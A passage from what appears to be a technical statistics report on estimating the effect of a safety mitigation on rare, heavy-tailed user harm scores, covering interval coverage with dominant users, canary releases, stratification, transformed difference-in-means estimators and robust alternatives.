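V = Σ [Aₖ × aₖ²/π² + (1 − Aₖ) × bₖ²/(1 − π)²] + a constant.

The normal term and the constant come from the other users. If there are no dominant users, only these two parts remain, so T is normal with variance at most 1 and the interval has at least 95% coverage. The formula for T also requires V to be certain to be positive, which holds, for example, if the other users' share of the variation does not shrink to zero as the trial grows.

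Both aₖ and bₖ appear in U, because the true effect depends on what would happen to the user in each arm. Only the observed one appears in V, because the estimated standard error is calculated only from harm that occurred. If a user's two potential outcomes are very different, that user can cause a large error in the estimate without widening the interval.

Coverage depends on how potential outcomes are paired within users. Suppose that in one trial, a single user would suffer the same extreme harm in either arm. In a second trial, the mitigation would prevent that harm for one user and cause it for another. The two trials have the same list of scores with the mitigation, the same list without it, and the same mean effect of zero.

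In the first trial, T is always close to 1 or −1. In the second, it is close to 1 or −1 half the time, when one extreme harm occurs. A quarter of the time both harms occur and cancel out, so T is close to 0. In the remaining quarter neither occurs, and T is approximately normal. A nominal 95% interval covers the true effect 100% of the time in the first trial and 98.75% in the second. A nominal 50% interval covers it 0% of the time in the first and 37.5% in the second. The developer can't tell which trial they are running, because they observe only one potential outcome per user.

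Coverage also depends on who happens to enrol. If severities have a tail index between 1 and 2, the largest user's share of the variation does not converge to a fixed number as the trial grows, and Chen and colleagues show that the distribution of T generally varies from one enrolled population to the next. Two developers could run identical trials on different random samples of users and get intervals with different true coverage, even if the number of users were unlimited.

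### Four users the mitigation doesn't affect

Suppose four users would each suffer harm of severity 1,000 in either arm, and everyone else's harm is too small to matter. The mitigation does nothing, so the true effect is zero. With a million users per arm, each extreme user shifts the estimate up or down by 1,000 points per million, depending on their arm. Each also adds 1,000² to the estimated variance whichever arm they land in, so the standard error is always √(4 × 1,000²) = 2,000 points per million.

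| Extreme users in mitigation arm | Probability | Estimate | T | Interval covers zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | −4,000 | −2 | No |
| 1 | 4/16 | −2,000 | −1 | Yes |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 4/16 | +2,000 | +1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1/16 | +4,000 | +2 | No |

All four users land in the same arm with probability 1/8, and T is then 2 or −2, just outside the limits of ±1.96. Coverage is therefore 87.5%. With only three such users, |T| would be at most √3, about 1.73, so the interval would always cover the true effect.

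### One user whose harm the mitigation would prevent

Now suppose one extreme user would suffer harm of severity 1,000 under the old system and none with the mitigation. This user contributes −500 points per million to the true effect among the enrolled users.

If the person is assigned to the control arm, the harm occurs. The estimate is −1,000 with a standard error of 1,000, so T is −0.5 and the interval covers the true effect of −500. If the person is assigned to the mitigation, the harm does not occur and the data contain no sign of it. The estimate is then close to zero, the standard error is tiny, and the interval misses −500. Coverage is therefore the probability that the person is assigned to the control arm, which is 50% with equal arms.

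The same argument applies, with the arms swapped, to a user whom the mitigation would harm. That harm appears only if the user gets the mitigation, so coverage equals the share of users assigned to the mitigation.

### How low coverage can go with equal arms

Chen and colleagues prove that in large trials with equal-sized arms, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of at least about 42%, whatever the harm scores. If the mitigation has the same effect on every user, so that aₖ = bₖ, coverage is at least about 84%.

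The proof pairs each assignment with its mirror image, in which all users swap arms. The two estimates have errors of equal size and opposite sign. The squared deviations visible in the two assignments add up to the total, so at least half the total is visible in one of them. That assignment's standard error is large enough that only an unlucky set of coin tosses could cause a miss. An existing bound on weighted sums of coin tosses limits the chance of that to 3.18 × 5%, or 15.9%. Coverage is therefore at least (1 − 0.159)/2, or 42%. When aₖ = bₖ, exactly half the total is visible in each assignment, so the floor rises to 1 − 0.159, or 84%.

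Neither floor can be raised much, because coverage is 50% in the example with one preventable harm and 87.5% in the example with four unaffected users. The 84% floor depends heavily on its assumption. If the mitigation could halve or double a user's deviation from the average, the same formula would give only 39%, below the general floor. These are worst cases, and average coverage in the paper's simulations with equal arms was mostly around 95% or higher.

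### The running example

The true standard error in the running example is 136 points per million users. The two arms together have an expected 0.15 events above severity 100, so 86% of trials have none. In those trials, the mean squared severity is 27 instead of 123.5, so with 150 events the estimated variance averages about 4,050, which corresponds to a standard error of 64. In the other 14% of trials, the average estimated variance corresponds to a standard error of about 330. The estimated variance is right on average, but the estimated standard error is usually either far too small or far too large.

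A typical trial therefore gives an estimate of about −135 and an interval from −260 to −10, which looks like fairly clear evidence that the mitigation works. With the true standard error, the interval around the same estimate would run from about −400 to +130.

The narrow interval still covers the true effect of −147, because the estimate also has less error when there is no extreme event. When an extreme event occurs, it moves the estimate by hundreds of points but widens the interval by about twice as much on each side. A rough calculation that sorts trials by their largest event gives overall coverage close to 95%. The usual analysis therefore roughly meets the requirement for coverage but not the one for an accurate standard error.

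Version B fails both. The table gives typical results by the number of severity-1,000 events that the mitigation causes, assuming no other event exceeds severity 100. The true effect is +353.

| Created events | Share of trials | Estimate | Estimated standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | −135 | 64 | −260 to −10 |
| 1 | 30% | +865 | 1,002 | −1,099 to +2,829 |
| 2 | 8% | +1,865 | 1,416 | −910 to +4,640 |

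In 61% of trials, the developer typically sees a benefit although the mitigation more than doubles expected harm. Almost all the intervals from these trials miss +353, the effect in the pool. A few include it because some other severe event widens them enough, and counting these, overall coverage is about 41%. This doesn't contradict the 42% floor, which applies to the effect among the enrolled users. Coverage of that effect is about 74%, partly because 37% of trials enrol nobody whom the mitigation would push into an extreme event.

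Trials that do contain a created event are not much more useful, because their intervals cover +353 but also include zero. A trial would need about five created events to show statistically significant harm, which happens in roughly one trial in 6,000. A different standard error formula can't solve this on its own, since no test of a mean can rule out an unseen catastrophe without some assumption about how bad harm can get.

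### Canary releases and holdouts

Developers often test with very unequal arms. In a canary release, a small share of users gets a change first, to limit any damage. In a holdout, nearly everyone gets the change and a small share stays on the old system for comparison. Chen and colleagues show that with unequal arms, coverage can fall to the smaller arm's share of users. Both of their floors already fail at a 40/60 split.

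Their formulas give these limits for the coverage of a nominal 95% interval when the extreme users described outweigh everyone else:

| Share of users with the mitigation | Four extreme users it doesn't affect | One extreme harm it would prevent | One extreme harm it would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 58.9% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% (canary) | 18.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 95% (holdout) | 18.5% | 5% | 95% |

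In a 5% canary release, the interval almost always misses an extreme harm that the mitigation would cause, because the susceptible user is probably in the control arm. If there are four extreme users and the mitigation does nothing, all four land in the control arm with probability 81%, and T is then −2, which falsely indicates a statistically significant benefit. A holdout usually misses the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, because the person at risk usually already has the mitigation.

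A developer could compare the 5% with an equally large random sample of the remaining users. That restores the 42% floor, but only for the effect among those 200,000 people. In Version B, about 90% of such groups would include nobody for whom the mitigation would cause an extreme event.

The default least-squares standard error in regression software can make the problem worse. Ma and colleagues show that when the arms are unequal in size, it divides each arm's variance by the wrong arm's share. In a 5% canary of Version B, nearly all the variance is in the small arm, so this standard error would be only 28% of the correct value even with unlimited data. Their own variance estimator, which they recommend for unequal arms, corrects the formula but still works only if the extreme events appear in the data.

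### What a stratified version would need

Existing theory for stratified trials relies on conditions that rule out dominant users. Liu and Yang (2019), in *Regression-adjusted average treatment effect estimates in stratified randomized experiments*, prove that the stratified estimator approaches a normal distribution, even with many small strata. They require that the largest squared distance between a score and its stratum's average, divided by the number of users, tends to zero. *A Combinatorial Central Limit Theorem for Stratified Randomization* (2024) similarly requires that users with unusually large deviations contribute a vanishing share of the variance.

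Chen and colleagues' theorem looks fairly easy to extend to trials with a few large strata. If the developer randomises completely within each stratum, each one is a separate trial, independent of the others. One could apply the limit law in each stratum, then add up the errors and the estimated variances with the right weights.

Permuted blocks also require a proof that dominant users are still assigned to the arms almost independently. This is very plausible in the running example, where the high-risk stratum has 100,000 users in blocks of four, so the chance that two particular users share a block is about 1 in 33,000. Stratifying therefore wouldn't help much with the four unaffected users, who would still all land in one arm with a probability of almost exactly 1/8. If all four were in the same block, they would split two and two and T would be 0, but the developer would have to identify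 them before the trial.

The theory is harder with many small strata. The mirror-image argument still works if every block is balanced, because swapping the arms gives another equally likely assignment. But assignments within a block aren't independent, so the bound on coin tosses would need a new proof.

Minimisation makes assignments depend on one another across strata as well. For outcomes with finite variance, Ma and colleagues handle this by requiring only that the imbalance in each stratum grow no faster than the square root of the number of users. When a few users dominate, limiting the total imbalance isn't enough, because T depends on which arm each of those users is assigned to. A proof would have to show that the dominant users' assignments behave like independent coin tosses, even though the tallies link every new assignment to earlier ones. Without such a proof, the 42% and 84%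 floors don't formally apply to a trial that uses minimisation.

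## Theory: the robust difference-in-means built for covariate-adaptive trials

The transformed difference-in-means replaces each outcome with a less extreme value before comparing the arms, which limits how much one user can change the estimate. Its stratified version is approximately normal in large trials under almost every assignment scheme, including minimisation, even when the outcome's variance is infinite. But the method requires the strong assumption that the treatment shifts every quantile of the outcome by the same amount.

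Athey and colleagues developed the estimator for trials that assign each user independently, and Li and colleagues extended it to covariate-adaptive assignment. Both papers require the outcome to have a smooth density. Harm scores don't have one because nearly all of them are zero. The examples below therefore use a continuous outcome, such as the change in a user's weekly hours on a chatbot.

### The shift assumption

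Let F₀ be the distribution of outcomes if nobody gets the treatment and F₁ the distribution if everybody does. The quantile F₀⁻¹(u) is the value that a share u of the control outcomes fall below, so F₀⁻¹(0.5) is the median. The quantile effect at u is the gap between the two distributions at that point:

Δ(u) = F₁⁻¹(u) − F₀⁻¹(u).

The shift assumption is that Δ(u) equals a constant τ for every u between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the median, the 99th percentile and the 99.99th percentile all move by τ, and the distribution keeps its shape.

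Individual effects can still differ. Suppose three users would have outcomes of 0, 10 and 20 without the treatment, and 15, 5 and 25 with it. Their individual effects are +15, −5 and +5. The treatment changes the sorted outcomes from 0, 10 and 20 to 5, 15 and 25, so every quantile rises by 5, which is also the mean effect.

Under the shift assumption, any average of the quantile effects with weights that sum to 1 equals τ. Equal weights give the difference in means. Athey and colleagues point out that, without extra information, no estimator of the mean effect is more efficient than the difference in means. The shift assumption lets the analyst put more weight on the quantiles where the effect can be estimated more precisely.

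The Cauchy distribution shows how much this can help. Its density is 1/[π(1 + y²)], and its tail index is 1, so it has no mean. With 10,000 users per arm, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.022 at the median and about 142 at the 99.9th percentile. If the two effects are known to be equal, there is no reason to use the estimate at the 99.9th percentile.

Athey and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that treatment effects tend to be small and often vary little, so a simple model of the effect is easier to believe than a simple model of the outcomes. That may be reasonable for an advert that slightly changes what people spend, but it is much less reasonable for a mitigation that prevents a few disasters and has no effect on anyone else.

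### How the transform limits extreme outcomes

The best transform depends on the density of the control outcomes, f₀. It starts from the score,

s(y) = −f₀′(y) / f₀(y),

which is the rate at which the log density falls as y increases. A high score means that an outcome at y is evidence that the whole distribution lies further to the right. The Fisher information, I, is the average of s(y)² over the control outcomes. The larger it is, the more precisely each outcome locates the distribution.

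The estimator replaces each outcome y with r(y) = s(y)/I, which has mean zero and variance 1/I. The Laplace density, centred at zero, falls off exponentially on both sides of its median.

| Control density | Score s(y) | Fisher information I | Transformed outcome r(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance σ² | y/σ² | 1/σ² | y |
| Laplace, scale 1 | −1 below zero, +1 above | 1 | −1 below zero, +1 above |
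| Cauchy, scale 1 | 2y/(1 + y²) | 1/2 | 4y/(1 + y²) |

The transform leaves normal outcomes unchanged, so the method reproduces the difference in means. With Laplace outcomes, the transform keeps only whether each outcome is above or below the median, and the method is equivalent to a difference in medians in large samples.

With Cauchy outcomes, r(y) rises to a maximum of 2 at y = 1 and then falls towards zero. It is 0.40 at y = 10 and 0.004 at y = 1,000. Because r(y) stays between −2 and 2, it has a finite variance of 2, although the raw outcomes have no finite variance. Other smooth power-law tails behave similarly. With tail index a, the score far out in the tail is close to (a + 1)/y, so doubling an extreme outcome roughly halves its influence.

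In a trial of n users, with a share p in the treatment arm, the estimator's large-sample variance is

1 / [n × p(1 − p) × I],

or 4/(nI) with equal arms. For 20,000 users with Cauchy outcomes, this gives a standard error of 0.02. The ordinary difference in means would miss the true shift by more than 2 in half of all trials, however many users enrolled. For Laplace outcomes the improvement is smaller, but the transform still halves the variance.

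### The algorithm

The analyst doesn't know f₀, so Athey and colleagues estimate it from part of the data and apply the resulting transform to the rest:

1. Split the users at random into halves A and B, each with half of each arm.
2. In half B, take the treatment arm's median minus the control arm's median. This is the starting estimate, τ̃.
3. In half B, estimate the control density and its derivatives with a kernel method, which places a small smooth bump at each observation and adds the bumps up. Calculate the estimated transform r̂ from these.
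4. In half A, subtract τ̃ from every treated outcome. Then transform the outcomes in both arms and correct the starting estimate:
 τ̂ = τ̃ + average of r̂(Y − τ̃) in the treatment arm − average of r̂(Y) in the control arm.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

If the density is known, steps 2 and 4 are enough, and we can do them by hand. Suppose the control outcomes follow the Cauchy density above, and each arm has five users. The medians are 0 and 1, so τ̃ = 1.

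| Arm | Outcomes | After subtracting τ̃ | Transformed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 400 | (unchanged) | −1.85, −1.60, 0, 1.60, 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Treatment | −0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | −1.5, −0.5, 0, 1, 2 | −1.85, −1.60, 0, 2.00, 1.60 | 0.03 |

The transformed estimate is 1 + 0.03 + 0.37 = 1.40. The ordinary difference in means is −78.5 because of the single outcome of 400. If that outcome were 4,000,000, the difference in means would be about −800,000, and the transformed estimate would still be 1.40.

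The starting estimate doesn't need to be very accurate. If τ̃ is slightly too high, the centred treated outcomes are too low by the same amount. The transform has an average slope of 1, so the average in step 4 falls by nearly as much and cancels the error. Athey and colleagues note that the effect at any fixed quantile could serve as the starting estimate.

Athey and colleagues prove that the variance in the limit is the same whether the analyst estimates the density's shape or knows it in advance. Under the shift assumption, the centred treated outcomes have the same distribution as the control outcomes, so an error in the estimated transform raises or lowers both averages equally and drops out of their difference. This argument relies on splitting the sample, so that the transform is estimated from different users than the ones it is applied to.

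Kernel estimates are least reliable in the far tail. There, the score divides one small number by another, so a density estimate close to zero can produce a huge score for the users whose influence the method should limit. Athey and colleagues note that truncating the tail in the density estimation can satisfy one of their technical conditions, and Li and colleagues truncate the estimated score.

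### Why balanced assignment breaks the original proof

The original proof assumes that each user's pair of assignment and outcome is independent of every other user's. The transform from half B is then independent of half A, and the errors of users in half A add up as independent errors do.

Covariate-adaptive assignment removes both properties. In a permuted block of four, any three users' assignments determine the fourth user's. If the random split puts three of them in half B and one in half A, the assignments in half B determine the arm of the user in half A. Under minimisation, this dependence can extend across the whole trial. Textbook results on kernel density estimates also don't apply directly, because they assume independent observations, which the control arm no longer provides.

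Outcomes are independent again if the analyst holds everyone's stratum and assignment fixed. One high-risk user's assignment to the control arm may have depended on another's, but their outcomes are still unrelated. Within each arm and stratum, the outcomes therefore behave like independent draws from that stratum's distribution, and only the number of draws depends on the assignment scheme. Li and colleagues show that kernel density estimation remains consistent under covariate-adaptive assignment, so the estimated transform still approaches the true one.

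### The conditions

Below, Sᵢ is user i's stratum, and Zᵢ is 1 if user i gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. Stratum s contains n(s) users, of whom n₁(s) get the treatment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Users are independent draws from one pool | (Yᵢ(1), Yᵢ(0), Sᵢ) are independent and identically distributed |
| Assignment depends only on strata and chance | {Yᵢ(1), Yᵢ(0)} ⊥ {Zᵢ}, given {Sᵢ} |
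| The treated share approaches one target in every stratum | n₁(s)/n(s) → p for every s |
| The treatment shifts the whole distribution | F₁⁻¹(u) − F₀⁻¹(u) = τ for every u |
| The control density is smooth, with finite information | f₀′ exists and 0 < I < ∞ |
| The estimated score approaches the true score | average of [ŝ(Y) − s(Y)]² → 0 |
| The starting estimate has the usual accuracy | √n × (τ̃ − τ) stays bounded in probability |

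None of these conditions requires a finite variance or even a finite mean.

The assignment conditions are mild. *On Efficient Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) uses very similar conditions and lists simple random sampling, stratified blocks and two kinds of biased coin among the schemes that meet them. Minimisation also meets them when the arms are equal in size, but not always when they are unequal.

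Li and colleagues released their work as a preprint in July 2024. The 2025 paper is closely related but instead studies the treatment's effect on the whole distribution of outcomes, such as the change in the share of users above a fixed level. That share is an average of zeros and ones, so an extreme outcome can't dominate it, and estimating it requires no shift assumption.

### The plain and stratified versions

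The variance of the ordinary difference in means has three parts: the spread within strata (W), the variation of the effect across strata (H) and the leftover imbalance (A). The variance of the transformed version has the same three parts, calculated with transformed outcomes instead of raw ones.

For stratum s, let q(s) be its share of users. Let m₁(s) and v₁(s) be the mean and variance of r(Y(1) − τ) in that stratum, and m₀(s) and v₀(s) the mean and variance of r(Y(0)). With b(s) as before (1 for coin tosses, 0 for permuted blocks) and equal arms in the last line,

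W = Σ q(s) × [v₁(s)/p + v₀(s)/(1 − p)],

H = Σ q(s) × [m₁(s) − m₀(s)]²,

A = Σ q(s) × b(s) × [m₁(s) + m₀(s)]².

Li and colleagues prove that the plain version, which ignores strata in the analysis, converges to τ and that its distribution approaches a normal distribution as the trial grows. Its variance is (W + H + A)/n. Besides the conditions in the table, this result requires the imbalances in different strata to behave like independent normal variables in large trials, which again excludes minimisation.

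Athey and colleagues estimate the variance by plugging an estimate of I into the formula 1/[n × p(1 − p) × I]. That formula gives the variance under coin tosses, (W + H + A)/n, so like the ordinary standard error it includes A in full whatever the balance. Li and colleagues find that it therefore overestimates the variance, by more when the balance is better. The excess can be much larger than for the ordinary standard error, because strata usually predict a bounded transform of the outcomes better than raw outcomes with a huge variance.

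The stratified version compares transformed outcomes within each stratum and then combines the results:

τ̂ = τ̃ + Σ q(s) × [average of r̂(Y − τ̃) in the treatment arm of s − average of r̂(Y) in the control arm of s].

As with the ordinary stratified estimator, A disappears and the large-sample variance is

(W + H)/n.

Li and colleagues show that this formula holds for nearly all covariate-adaptive schemes, including minimisation. The analyst can estimate W and H from the means and variances of the transformed outcomes in each arm and stratum, without knowing b(s). A developer who isn't sure exactly how the assignment software worked can still use the formula, provided that assignment depended only on strata and chance and the treated shares approached their target.

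### A variance worked out by hand

Suppose control outcomes follow the Laplace density with scale 1, so the transformed outcome is +1 above the median and −1 below it. The trial has equal-sized arms and two equal-sized strata. In the high stratum, 80% of users are above the overall median, compared with 20% in the low stratum. The treatment adds τ to everyone's outcome.

In the high stratum the transformed outcomes average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, with or without the treatment. Their variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. In the low stratum the average is −0.6 and the variance is again 0.64. So

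W = 2 × (0.64 + 0.64) = 2.56,

H = 0, because the strata have the same averages in both arms,

A = b × 1.2² = 1.44b.

The table gives n times the variance of each estimator, next to the value that Athey and colleagues' formula assumes.

| Assignment scheme | b | Plain version | Stratified version | Athey and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Wei's urn design | 1/3 | 3.04 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
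| Permuted blocks or Efron's coin | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Minimisation | no general value | not covered | 2.56 | 4.00 |

With 10,000 users and permuted blocks, the true standard error is 0.016 and the formula gives 0.020. A nominal 95% interval based on the formula would be valid but a quarter wider than necessary, covering the true effect about 98.6% of the time. A stratified comparison of the raw outcomes would have a standard error of 0.026, so in this example the transform reduces the standard error by more than the corrected variance formula does.

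H is zero here because the shift holds within each stratum. The assumption about the overall distribution doesn't guarantee that. In an extreme case, the treatment could make the two strata trade places, so that 80% of treated users in the low stratum end up above the new median. The overall distribution would still shift by exactly τ, but H would be 1.44 and A would be 0. All the estimators in the table would then have a variance of 4.00/n, and neither balancing nor stratifying would reduce it.

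### If the treatment doesn't move every quantile equally

Chen and colleagues observe that methods designed for heavy-tailed outcomes change either the estimator or the estimand. The transformed difference-in-means changes only the estimator if the shift assumption holds, but if the assumption fails it changes the estimand too. Both Athey and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe the new target as a weighted average of quantile effects,

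∫ Δ(u) × w(u) du, where w(u) = s′(F₀⁻¹(u)) / I.

The weight at a quantile is the slope of the transform there. If the treatment raises an outcome slightly, the average in step 4 changes a lot where the transform is steep and not at all where it is flat. For normal outcomes, the slope is 1 everywhere and the target is the mean effect. For Laplace outcomes, all the weight is on the median.

For Cauchy outcomes the weights are −4 cos(2πu) sin²(πu), which is positive between the 25th and 75th percentiles and negative outside that range. Where the weights are negative, the transform slopes downwards, so a treatment that raises an outcome from 1 to 3 lowers its transformed value from 2.0 to 1.2.

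These negative weights can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose the treatment raises the top quarter of Cauchy outcomes by 10 and changes nothing else. The average of the quantile effects is +2.5, but the weights above the 75th percentile sum to −0.068, so the weighted average is −0.68. The one-step estimator, starting from the unchanged median, would settle at about −0.25. If high outcomes were harmful, either figure would make a harmful treatment look slightly helpful.

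Athey and colleagues suggest restricting the weights to be zero or more if negative weights are a concern. This works for the version of their estimator that averages quantile effects directly. The one-step version, which Li and colleagues build on, has the same negative weights implicitly. Negative weights aren't limited to the Cauchy distribution. They arise in any exact power-law tail, because the score falls as the outcome grows. The method was designed for these heaviest-tailed outcomes.

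Even so, Athey and colleagues recommend the estimator when the shift assumption is only roughly true, because a weighted average of quantile effects still has a causal meaning. That is a fair defence if the question is whether the treatment affects typical users. It is weaker for a decision about total harm, because the weights depend on the shape of the control density rather than on the decision maker's choice. Two trials with identical quantile effects but differently shaped control distributions would have different targets.

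An analyst can't tell from the data whether the assumption holds in the extreme tail, where it matters most. Plotting the estimated quantile effects shows whether they are level across the middle of the distribution. But in the Cauchy example, the standard error at the 99.9th percentile was 142, so even a tail effect of 100 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The estimator is precise because it assumes that the effect in the tail is the same as the effect in the middle, which can be measured well.

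The standard error has a further problem when the shift assumption fails. Athey and colleagues warn that their fully adaptive estimators then no longer converge at the usual rate, in which the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of users. An estimator using a transform fixed in advance would still approach its weighted average at that rate. But when the transform is estimated, its errors stop cancelling because the two arms no longer have the same distribution after centring.

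Those errors shrink slowly. When the number of users rises a hundredfold, the error in a standard kernel estimate of a density's second derivative at one point falls by a factor of only about 2.8, whereas the error in an average falls by a factor of 10. The usual variance formula omits this extra error, so the interval may be too narrow even for the weighted average, let alone the mean effect. Li and colleagues' estimators also learn the transform from the data, so stratifying shouldn't prevent this problem.

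As a partial remedy, Athey and colleagues propose a trimmed estimator. It discards the lowest share α and the highest share β of outcomes in each arm and compares the averages of the rest. The analyst chooses α and β to minimise the estimated variance. The estimator needs no estimates of density derivatives and gives no quantile effect a negative weight. They prove that, with the right trimming shares, it is as precise as possible for a family of densities that look normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, again under the shift assumption. But it gives no weight to quantile effects in the trimmed tails. With β = 0.01, the estimator's target would be zero for a treatment that changed only the top 1% of outcomes. Choosing β to minimise the estimated variance also tends to remove more of the tail when the tail is heavier.

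Athey and colleagues also allow models other than a constant shift. In the proportional model, the treatment multiplies every quantile by the same factor θ. For positive outcomes, this is a constant shift of log θ on the log scale, so Li and colleagues' stratified method could in principle estimate θ from log-transformed outcomes. The estimate of the mean effect would still be imprecise, because that effect is (θ − 1) times the mean control outcome, which is hard to estimate when the tail is heavy.

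Athey and colleagues respond by estimating the mean effect among the enrolled users instead. If θ were known to be 0.5, a control user with an outcome of 40 would have had 20 under treatment, and a treated user with 20 would have had 40 without it. The analyst could fill in every missing outcome and calculate the enrolled users' mean effect exactly, but the effect in the wider pool would remain uncertain.

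## Theory: what robust estimators measure when most users suffer no harm

When 99.99% of harm scores are zero, the transformed difference-in-means estimates the effect on users who suffer no harm, which is zero. Most other robust estimators are more useful, but they usually measure the change in the number of events, or in harm with the worst cases scaled down. In Version B, where the mitigation more than doubles expected harm, most of these other estimators show a benefit.

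### The shift assumption and a spike at zero

Under the shift assumption, the mitigation in the main version of the running example would move every quantile by the mean harm effect, −0.000147. Users who score zero (no harm) without the mitigation would score −0.000147 with it, and an event of severity 40 would fall only to 39.99985. The table shows what the mitigation does instead.

| Users per million with a higher score | Control | Mitigation | Mitigation, Version B |
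|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 63 | 1,000 |

The effect is zero for 99.99% of the distribution, then −1.2, −1.7, −8 and −37 at the four higher quantiles in the table. It also changes sign in Version B, reaching +900 in the last row. No single shift comes close to describing either pattern.

The spike at zero also means harm scores lack the smooth density the method needs, so their Fisher information is undefined. Similarly, *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) warns that tree-based models that fit one smooth function across the spike are substantially biased and that the coverage of their intervals falls sharply.

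Software may still print an answer. The starting estimate is the difference in medians, which is exactly zero. The kernel method then replaces the spike with a narrow bell curve of width h, a setting that the software usually chooses. The algorithm of Athey and colleagues estimates the information from the curvature of the log density, which for this bell curve is 1/h². With equal arms, the reported standard error is therefore

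√(4h²/n) = 2h/√n.

A common rule of thumb would set h at around 0.005 severity points. With two million users, the standard error is then 7 points per million users, compared with 136 for the difference in means. Unharmed users add nothing to the correction step, because the score is zero at the centre of the bell curve. Harmed users add very little if the software truncates large scores, as Li and colleagues advise. The estimate is then near zero, with an interval of roughly −14 to +14, which excludes the true effect in both versions. Halving h would halve the interval's width without adding information about harm.

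The narrow interval follows from the shift assumption. If the mitigation shifted every score, the spike would move too, and we could read the shift almost exactly from its new position. The spike is at zero in both arms, so the estimated shift is zero. Adding a little random noise to every score would create a smooth density but lead to the same conclusion.

Li and colleagues give a second formula for the information, the average squared score. With smooth outcomes, the two formulas agree in large samples. Here the squared score is zero for every unharmed user, so the result depends on about a hundred harmed users and on where the software truncates. The standard error can therefore change greatly with the choice of formula, even though in theory that choice should not matter.

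### Proportional effects and logarithms

The proportional model of Athey and colleagues multiplies every quantile by a factor θ. Zero times θ is still zero, so the model can't change the share of unharmed users. It can represent a mitigation that makes harm milder, but the one in the running example only makes harm rarer. Matching the medians can't provide a starting value for θ either, because both medians are zero and 0 = θ × 0 holds for every θ.

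Fitting θ to the upper tail alone gives a misleading estimate. With a tail index of 1.5, halving the number of events has the same effect on the far tail as multiplying every severity by 0.63. An analyst who fitted θ to the tail would therefore report that harm fell by 37%, when it fell by 50%.

Analysts often use log(1 + Y) when outcomes include zeros. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) proves that if a treatment changes the share of zeros, the average effect on such a scale can be any size, depending on the units. Chen and Roth re-analysed a South African trial that gave jobseekers certified test results to show to employers. The original analysis used a similar transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine, and found an effect of 0.201 on weekly hours worked. The effect was 0.417 with the same data in yearly hours and 0.031 in full-time equivalents.

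The problem is worse for harm scores because severity points have no natural unit. In the main version, the mitigation lowers the total of log(1 + Y) by about 56 per million users. If the developer multiplied every severity by 100, so that minor harms scored 100 instead of 1, the fall would be about 264. In Version B, the two figures are 53 and 258, so the mitigation shows a benefit on both scales.

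If the developer wants a percentage, Chen and Roth suggest dividing the mean effect by the control mean. This gives −50% in the main version and +120% in Version B, whatever the units. Poisson regression can estimate this percentage, but without covariates the estimate depends only on the ratio of the two arm averages, so it is as vulnerable to extreme events as the difference in means.

### Comparing only harmed users

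Dropping users with zero harm and comparing severity among the rest can mislead, because the mitigation affects who is harmed. Suppose a mitigation prevents the milder half of events, those below severity 1.6, and changes nothing else. Total harm falls by 62 points per million users and nobody is worse off, but average severity among harmed users rises from 2.94 to 4.64.

If the mitigation never causes harm to someone who would otherwise have escaped it, we can split the difference in average severity into two parts:

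difference = effect on users harmed either way + q × (S − P).

Here q is the share of control events that the mitigation prevents. S is the average severity, under the old system, for users who would suffer harm in either arm, and P is the average severity of the prevented events. In the example, the first part is zero, q is 0.5, S is 4.64 and P is 1.24, so the second part is the whole rise of 1.70. This second part is selection bias. It is zero if the mitigation prevents mild and severe events equally often, as in the main version, but the data don't show which events it prevented.

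Without that knowledge, the developer can only bound the effect for users harmed either way. Chen and Roth recommend the economist David Lee's method, which considers the most extreme ways of dividing the control group's events into prevented and unprevented ones. In the main version, the unprevented half could be the most severe or the mildest, so the effect on severity could be anywhere from −1.70 to +1.70, even with unlimited data. Version B violates the method's assumption that the mitigation never causes new harm.

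In the jobseekers' trial, the bounds on the effect for people who would have worked anyway were −6.7 and +2.8 hours a week. To get a single estimate, Chen and Roth had to assume how many hours people who worked only because of the certificates worked compared with this group. The estimate was −1.0 hours if both groups worked equally long hours and +1.0 if the newly employed worked half as much.

Two-part models, which estimate the chance of harm and its severity separately, have the same problem. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) applies one to an experiment on workers' gym visits and finds that the treatments affected the excess of zeros but not the counts in the other part of the model. A similar result for harm would suggest that a mitigation made events rarer but no less severe. That conclusion is justified only if the users still harmed resemble those whom the mitigation protected.

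Multiplying the two parts gives mean harm without selection bias, provided that the severity model is right. If an analyst wrongly assumed that log severity was normally distributed, the estimated average severity in the running example would be about 2.43 instead of 2.94.

### What other robust estimators report

The estimators below summarise each arm separately and take the difference, except for Hodges–Lehmann, which compares users across arms. The figures are rough calculations of typical estimates or long-run averages, in points per million users.

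| Estimator | How it works | Main version | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average score | −147 | +353 |
| Winsorised mean | Average of min(Y, 10) | −118 | −113 |
| Trimmed mean | Average without the six highest scores | −107 | −105 |
| Huber | θ that minimises Huber's loss, with a limit of 10 | −118 | −113 |
| Median of means | Median of 100 block averages | −134 | −134 |
| Catoni | θ that balances logarithmically damped deviations, with a scale of 41 | −139 | −20 |
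| Hodges–Lehmann | Median difference over all pairs of one user from each arm | 0 | 0 |

### Winsorising and trimming

Winsorising replaces any score above a cut-off with the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10, an event of severity 1,000 counts as 10. Average severity falls from 2.94 to 2.37, so halving the events lowers the total by 118 points instead of 147. The mean square falls much further, from 123.5 to 9.6, which lowers the standard error from 136 to 38.

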